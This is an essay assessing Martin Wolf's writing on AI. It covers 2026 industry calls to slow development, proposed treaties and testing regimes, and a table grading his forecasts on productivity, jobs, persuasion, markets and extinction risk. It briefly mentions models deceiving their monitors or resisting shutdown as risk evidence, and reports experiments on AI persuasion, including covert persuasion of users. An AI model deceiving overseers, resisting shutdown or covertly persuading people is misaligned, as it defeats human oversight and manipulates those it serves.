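Wolf had already called for sharing the gains in his 2014 columns, though he no longer specified a tax or a basic income. He wrote about the danger in stronger terms than ever before, warning that civilisation "might not survive" the shocks that AI threatens to cause. This is much closer to existential risk in the strict sense than his use of the word "existential" two weeks earlier, but the warning is still conditional and he gave no probability.

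None of the four remedies is a slowdown in AI development. Testing would delay a model's release, but the company could keep building the next one in the meantime. That is a serious gap, because Wolf had been alarmed by the account in Anthropic's post of AI building its successor, which happens inside the laboratory before there is anything to release.

### The September column

In September, people inside the AI industry raised the alarm. Bryant (2026) recounts in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* that Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, responded that the chance of AI wiping out humankind within ten years was above 10 per cent. Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman told the United Nations Security Council that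 it did not matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, since "none of these levels are remotely acceptable".

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, although some of them had been open adversaries a few months earlier. Folha de S.Paulo's *Os dez dias que fizeram soar o alerta sobre IA* (2026), a Reuters report in Portuguese, adds that executives of rival companies wanted outside audits, and that investors still kept their billions in the industry.

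Wolf supported the slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), published on 21 September, summarises his position that slowing innovation will be hard, "both practically and politically", but is the right decision. The headline expresses the precautionary argument that people who warn of an irreversible catastrophe gain nothing from being proved right.

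Wolf had argued in June that Anthropic could not control what its competitors did, however much it wanted to slow down. When the heads of the competing companies ask together for a slower pace, that obstacle is smaller, at least among the American companies, though the race with China remains.

Several writers doubted that the companies meant it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) had already argued in June that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before publishing its post. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that a costly race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales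 pitch.

MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* found that the model behind the hacking incident that had caused the alarm was defective and badly trained, not too clever. It asked whether the leaders were in a hurry to limit the risk or to limit the damage to their own companies.

These doubts weaken one of Wolf's inferences. He reasoned that if "even Anthropic" is afraid, the danger must be real, but the company's fear is weaker evidence if a slowdown might help it. Its report that AI systems do a growing share of its development work is a factual claim, however, and outsiders can check it whatever the company's motives. A badly trained model that breaks into other people's computers is also a good reason for testing, perhaps a better one than a hypothetical superintelligence.

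In *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the harms worse but denied that the industry can restrain itself. He observed that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's flotation. Amodei had likened the outside monitoring of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Wolf was on Karpf's side in June, when he wrote that society could not rely on the self-restraint of AI's creators and called for criminal liability. By that standard, a slowdown that companies run for themselves would not be enough.

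### Can he borrow from nuclear weapons and drugs?

In early June Wolf wrote that controls on nuclear weapons and drugs could not be precedents for AI. Within two weeks he had proposed a disarmament treaty and a testing regime like the one for drugs. He did not explain the change, but looking at what he borrowed from those controls resolves much of the contradiction.

Wolf defended the comparison with nuclear weapons by arguing that AI, too, might bring great harms, but that does not show that the same controls would work. He also borrowed the idea of a treaty, which is harder to defend because he had earlier ruled out the nuclear precedent on the grounds that companies own AI. Ferguson's account partly answers this objection, since only a small number of companies run the commercial race and two governments could regulate them. The answer gets weaker as the technology spreads, and in 2025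 Wolf had taken DeepSeek's success as a sign that it would. AI is also harder to inspect, because arms-control inspectors can count missiles and visit enrichment plants, whereas anyone can copy a program. Wolf did not say what inspectors would count under an AI treaty.

He borrowed from drug regulation the principle that a seller must show a product is safe before releasing it. His 2023 objection, that nobody can foresee all the effects of a general purpose technology, still holds for two of his three kinds of harm. No laboratory test can show whether a model will make people intellectually lazy or put a tenth of a country's clerks out of work. But drug-style testing makes sense for specific dangers, because testers can check whether a model helps a novice break into a bank's computers or make a pathogen, without having to predict its effects on society.

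Wolf also claimed that tests must apply globally because the AI business is competitive. But drug companies compete fiercely too, and national regulators manage because each controls entry to its own market. The better reason for global tests is that criminals can use an untested model in one country to attack computers in another, whereas an untested drug mostly harms the people who take it.

### Why urge a policy that will probably fail?

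Recommending something that is unlikely to succeed can be reasonable if the benefit would be large enough to justify the cost of trying. Patients accept treatments with low odds for the same reason. If a treaty has a one in ten chance of preventing $1 trillion of damage, the attempt is worth $100 billion on average, so it makes sense to try if it costs less than that.

In June Wolf asked for a treaty between the United States and China. That fits his pessimism, because if negotiators meet and sign nothing, they have lost only some time. His pessimism is hard to reconcile with slowing down before there is a treaty. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the damage could be severe, as Wolf's own example of China's lost naval power suggests.

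He also thought the odds might improve, because public fear of economic and social disruption might make room for regulation. Feltri (2026), in *Fermare l’ia?*, also expected change to come from the public. He thought democracy would decide the matter, and saw the first signs in protests against data centres. Brynjolfsson had collected thousands of economists' signatures for a statement that economists, politicians and technology leaders must act at once to steer AI. Feltri predicted that it would achieve nothing, like a similar appeal in 2023, because no two economists agree on how to do it. Wolf's columns are also appeals, so Feltri's criticism applies to them too, but they are addressed to voters as much as to experts.

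### The case against him

Some readers told Wolf he had no right to comment because he was not an expert. He replied that a democracy is "a shared political project", in which everyone may help decide how to manage dangerous technologies, as with the atomic bomb. He added that the technology magnates had lost any claim to decide alone after the damage done by social media.

This is a good defence of his right to speak, but it can't show that he is correct. A columnist can argue as well as an engineer about who should go to prison when an AI system kills someone, because that is a question for citizens. But Wolf relied on Anthropic's word for the technical claim that Mythos can disable a hospital. He also asserted, without argument, that programs do not feel and are not conscious. He didn't need to be so sure, because his case for human liability would stand either way.

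The strongest objection to a slowdown came from the Portuguese economist Filipe Garcia (2026), who argued in *É inteligente abrandar a IA?* that if today's leaders hold back, whether from ethical scruples or lack of money, they merely give time and resources to those who do not. Events in September support him. Cabrita-Mendes (2026), in *A IA ‘má’ chegou ao mundo muito mais depressa*, reported that Donald Trump and China both rejected a slowdown because neither wanted to lose ground.

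Garcia's argument is very strong if the danger is that a rival will gain wealth or military power, but weaker if the danger is that nobody can control AI, because then it matters little which country builds it first. Wolf feared both and never said which he feared more. If he mainly feared rivals' power, he needed China's agreement before anyone slowed down, but if he mainly feared loss of control, even a slowdown by the leaders alone could be worth something, provided they used the time to make their systems safer.

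Slowing AI also faces an economic objection. A reader of Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, favoured an international agreement to slow AI but asked whether it would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy. Wolf's analysis in June implies that the risk is real, since he thought the market "bubbly" and the investment surge unsustainable. It also implies that a crash may come even without an agreement, and that the data centres, like the railway tracks, would still be there afterwards. The objection that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits is harder to dismiss. In 2025 Wolf had hoped that AI might bring decades of medical progress within a few years, and every year of delay would postpone those cures for people who are already ill. When he wished for a pause in June, he did not weigh that harm against the dangers of AI.

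In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill argued that without stronger safeguards, a disaster might provoke a furious public backlash and excessive regulation, so caution now could bring AI's benefits sooner. Even an enthusiast for those benefits could accept this argument. It depends on a disaster being likely, but not on a belief that AI will cause human extinction.

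Wolf's recommendation had changed completely since 2023, but he still saw much the same obstacles. In June 2026 he still expected regulation to fail because companies and governments were racing. By September he was calling a slowdown "hard", which is milder than saying that humanity cannot stop itself. He now wanted a treaty because of the same rivalry that had earlier made him resigned.

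## How well have his judgements held up?

Wolf rarely attaches a date or a probability to what he writes about AI, so a reader can't simply mark most of his columns right or wrong. A few of his statements are forecasts, such as "We will not halt this revolution either", from May 2023. He deserves credit when these hold, because events could have refuted them. Many more are conditional warnings. In the same column, he wrote that "we might have more powerful monopolies and plutocrats", which is compatible with any outcome. Such a warning can be checked by asking whether the technology has developed as he feared, and then whether the harm followed. His most precise numbers are other people's estimates. He is responsible for choosing them and for any caveat he left out, but not for the calculations.

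On that basis, his main checkable claims come out as follows:

| Claim | Year | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology will raise productivity only modestly | 2015 | Gains from AI still small and disputed | Right so far |
| AI might add 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth (Goldman Sachs) | 2023 | No clear sign of a gain that large | Too early |
| 47 per cent of US jobs are at high risk (Frey and Osborne) | 2014 | Unemployment at 4.0 per cent | Too early |
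| Skilled, well-paid work is the safest (Frey and Osborne) | 2014 | White-collar jobs down, other jobs up | Wrong so far |
| Educated office workers will be hit hardest | 2023 | Same figures, with the young worst affected | Right direction, cause unproven |
| AI might make political manipulation far more effective | 2023 | AI out-persuades skilled humans in experiments | Ability shown, effect on elections unknown |
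| The AI market is bubbly but based on reality | 2026 | Huge profits at Nvidia, wild swings in Anthropic's shares | Right about demand, too early on returns |
| Nobody will halt AI | 2023 | No halt | Right so far |
| The US and China are unlikely to co-operate on safety | 2025 | Talks, but no treaty | Mostly right |
| Regulation will probably fail | 2026 | Three major bills in Congress, none of them law | Too early |

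### Productivity

Wolf's modest 2015 forecast was right for most of the following decade. Output per hour in American business grew by roughly 2 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.3 per cent he had quoted for 2004 to 2012, but well below the 2.8 per cent that Goldman's estimate implied. Some of the improvement also came before companies had generative AI to use.

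Employers reported very little effect from AI on productivity. Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years*, an economist's blog post from February 2026, summarises a survey by Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and other economists. It covered the previous three years and nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used some form of AI, 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity, and the average gain was 0.29 per cent. An extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would have produced a gain of about 4.6 per cent over three years.

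Executives may be poor judges of this. The same post describes a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. If managers overrate AI in the same way, the true gain was even smaller. But both studies covered tools much weaker than the agents firms could buy by late 2026, so neither is a good guide to the next few years.

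The economist Jason Furman estimated in November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effects of the stock market boom. This increase came from extra spending, which could stop, rather than from higher output per hour of work. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large", which casts doubt on the "hidden jump" in output that Wolf had cited in June.

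None of this refutes Goldman's estimate, because the bank did not say when the boom would start, and the gains from electricity were also slow to arrive. Frey (2026), who helped produce the 47 per cent figure, now gives a reason to expect another delay. Companies that want AI agents to move money and file paperwork need audit trails, standards of due diligence and courts that accept the results. A federal judge in Texas, for instance, makes lawyers certify that they have verified any passage drafted by AI. Institutions like these change much more slowly than the models do.

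Wolf also chose a very optimistic figure in Goldman's. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by around 0.5 per cent in ten years. Goldman's 1.5 points a year would compound to 16 per cent more output per worker over the same period. The two measures differ, since new machines can raise output per worker without raising total factor productivity, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity, and in 2023 Wolf gave his readers only the optimistic end of the range.

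### Jobs

The period covered by the 47 per cent estimate ends in about 2033. *Robot wars* (2016), from the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, notes that Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 about jobs susceptible to automation over the next two decades. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Low unemployment doesn't disprove an estimate of how many jobs are exposed to automation, but it does count against anyone who read the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment.

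The claim that skilled work was safest is easier to judge because it covered a shorter period. In the 2014 column that The Irish Times reprinted, Wolf quoted Frey and Osborne's view that computers would mainly replace low-skill, low-wage jobs "in the near future". Twelve years later, white-collar employment is the weaker part of the job market. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that it had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict.

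These figures closely fit Wolf's 2023 warning about the educated middle class, but they don't show that AI is responsible. The report names AI only as a possible cause, and it attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. The decline began when ChatGPT was five months old and could do very little office work unaided. By then, interest rates had also risen sharply, and technology companies were shrinking after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

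Better evidence comes from comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, because high interest rates should affect both. A Stanford group did this and found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable, according to *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026). The decline is relative to other workers, so it doesn't mean that 16 per cent of these young workers were dismissed. The pattern makes sense if firms give AI the tasks they used to give to trainees. It also fits the fall in graduate recruitment that Wolf and Krugman discussed in 2025.

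Few workers have been laid off directly because of AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers normally lay off well over a million. The count is rough, since companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it is the real reason. In Bloom and Davis's survey, more than 90 per cent of executives reported no effect on employment.

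Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. In 2023 the bank ranked construction among the occupations least exposed to AI, and Wolf repeated this. The ranking looks good, but partly because AI companies are paying for buildings, which has nothing to do with whether AI can do builders' work. These jobs may vanish when the investment slows.

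Wolf's boldest claim about work is still untested. In June 2026 he wrote on FT中文网 that there was "a good chance that AI will in time devastate the labour market". The evidence so far shows that young office workers are having a hard time, which is far short of devastation, but "in time" could mean decades.

### Persuasion and elections

AI now has the persuasive power that Wolf worried about in 2023. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the more convincing result, because people are much more willing to tell a researcher they have changed their minds than to give money.

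Harari had feared covert persuasion by AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The gap may be different for other policies.

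Neither experiment can show what AI does to an election. Researchers recruit people who agree to take part, while a campaign has to find voters willing to sit through a conversation. If 2 per cent of the electorate did so and the whole 21-point shift turned into votes, the result would move by about 0.4 points, enough to decide only a very close race. The opposing campaign can also use the same software. Experiments of this kind don't measure the slower damage Wolf described, in which people see so many perfect fakes that they stop believing true reports.

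### Einstein's theory and the mathematics of 2026

Wolf's general relativity test was a challenge, not a prediction. AI has since done work in mathematics that would make a human famous. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

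These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out. But they differ from Wolf's test because in each case a mathematician had written down the exact statement to prove, and a computer can check the proof line by line. Physicists in 1906 had no such statement, so Einstein had to formulate the problem as well as solve it.

Others have proposed the same test. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025), submitted 17 days before Wolf's column appeared, presents it as a practical way to detect superintelligence. Hassabis prefers an easier version, in which a system with knowledge only from before 1905 must come up with special relativity, and said in May 2026 that current systems "clearly can't" pass. A hobbyist has already run that version, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*.

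Nobody appears to have run Wolf's harder test on a leading model, and a fair version would be hard to set up. Everything printed by 1906 is a tiny fraction of the text that companies use to train a modern system. A model trained on it alone would be much weaker than today's best, so if it failed, the cause might be too little training text rather than a lack of genius. Researchers could instead remove everything that depends on relativity from a full modern collection, but the theory turns up in school textbooks, satellite manuals and science fiction, and a few missed sentences could give the answer away.

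### The bubble

In June 2026 Wolf judged the AI market "bubbly" but "based on reality". Nvidia's sales and profits support the second part of that judgement. In November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026).

But data centres accounted for about 93 per cent of that revenue, so Nvidia's profits come largely from other companies' spending on AI. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies alone would invest $527 billion in 2026. Nvidia's accounts show that these companies are buying chips, but whether the chips will earn the money back depends on what customers eventually pay for AI. Wolf had warned that Nvidia's earnings might not last once the surge in investment was over.

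Anthropic's flotation supports the first half of his verdict. The company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed 17 per cent up on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week they had fallen below the offer price, and by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune. That is a swing of more than $600 billion in under a fortnight. Nothing Anthropic sells can have changed in value that quickly, so investors have very little idea what the company is worth.

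Some economists think Wolf was too kind. Servaas Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that AI companies are "light-years away" from making a profit on their language models and that the bubble is about to pop. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, was more cautious, writing in its annual report that the investment boom raises questions of sustainability (quoted in West Coast Stat Views, *As previously mentioned, sometimes it's less about the facts*, 2026). Wolf's comparison with the railways allows for a crash, which makes his position hard to refute. The comparison would be wrong if AI revenue collapsed along with share prices and the data centres stood idle.

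### Control

Nobody has halted AI, so Wolf's 2023 forecast stands. The industry leaders who called for restraint in September didn't ask for a halt either. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Amodei wanted companies to increase AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators as Anthropic had. Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, advised developers to "run as fast as you can".

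One event in 2026 counts against Wolf's fatalism. Görgen writes that an American executive order in June pulled a frontier model (one of the most capable) from the world market "with the stroke of a pen". The order also scheduled a process for reviewing such models before their release to trusted partners. Governments can evidently stop an AI product if they want to. The order did not stop research, but it suggests that the obstacle to a wider halt is a lack of political will rather than the nature of the technology.

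Wolf's doubts about China and the United States have mostly held up. Chatham House explains the deadlock much as he might: the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models. In July, China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization. In September, according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

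That is more contact than Wolf expected in January 2025, and much less than the disarmament treaty he asked for in June 2026. It may still lead to a broader agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests two months later. They took another nine years to agree limits on missiles. Chatham House thinks AI may follow the same course, with lasting rules agreed only after a crisis has made inaction untenable.

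*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two come close to what Wolf wanted in June. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

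In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) went further than Wolf in one respect. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would apply inside the laboratory, where Wolf's proposal to test models before release has no effect. Amodei's plan also includes mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself.

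Wolf wrote in June that the attempt to regulate AI would "in all probability" fail. He did not define failure, and six months is too short to judge the prediction. He is right so far if he meant that the United States and China would not sign a binding treaty. If he meant that no government would manage to restrain its own companies, the June order is already a partial counterexample, and Congress could provide a better one with a single vote.

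### Extinction

We cannot judge a warning of extinction from the fact that people are still alive. The lower limit of Hubinger's estimate is a 10 per cent risk over a decade, which, if spread evenly, gives a 99 per cent chance of surviving any particular year. If the risk over the decade is only 0.1 per cent, that chance is 99.99 per cent. A safe year is almost equally likely under either estimate, so it is almost no help in deciding which is right. The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly. If the danger comes from machines more capable than any that exist today, the safe years before anyone builds them are hardly evidence at all.

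Other evidence does bear on the risk, which is higher if capable models deceive the people who monitor them or resist being switched off, if they help novices make pathogens, or if they can develop their successors with little human help. It is lower if engineers can predict how a new model will behave before they run it, and if their methods keep working as models improve. Near misses are especially useful evidence, as in aviation, where investigators learn from planes that almost collided. The hacking incident that alarmed the industry in 2026 was a near miss. If a badly trained model was to blame, as MIT Technology Review reported, better training may prevent a repeat, and the important evidence will be whether well-trained models do the same.

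Wolf's own warning, that civilisation might not survive the shocks that AI threatens, covers more than extinction and is a little easier to test. It depends partly on how well societies recover from damage, and a country can check how quickly its hospitals, banks and power grids are working again after a serious cyber attack.
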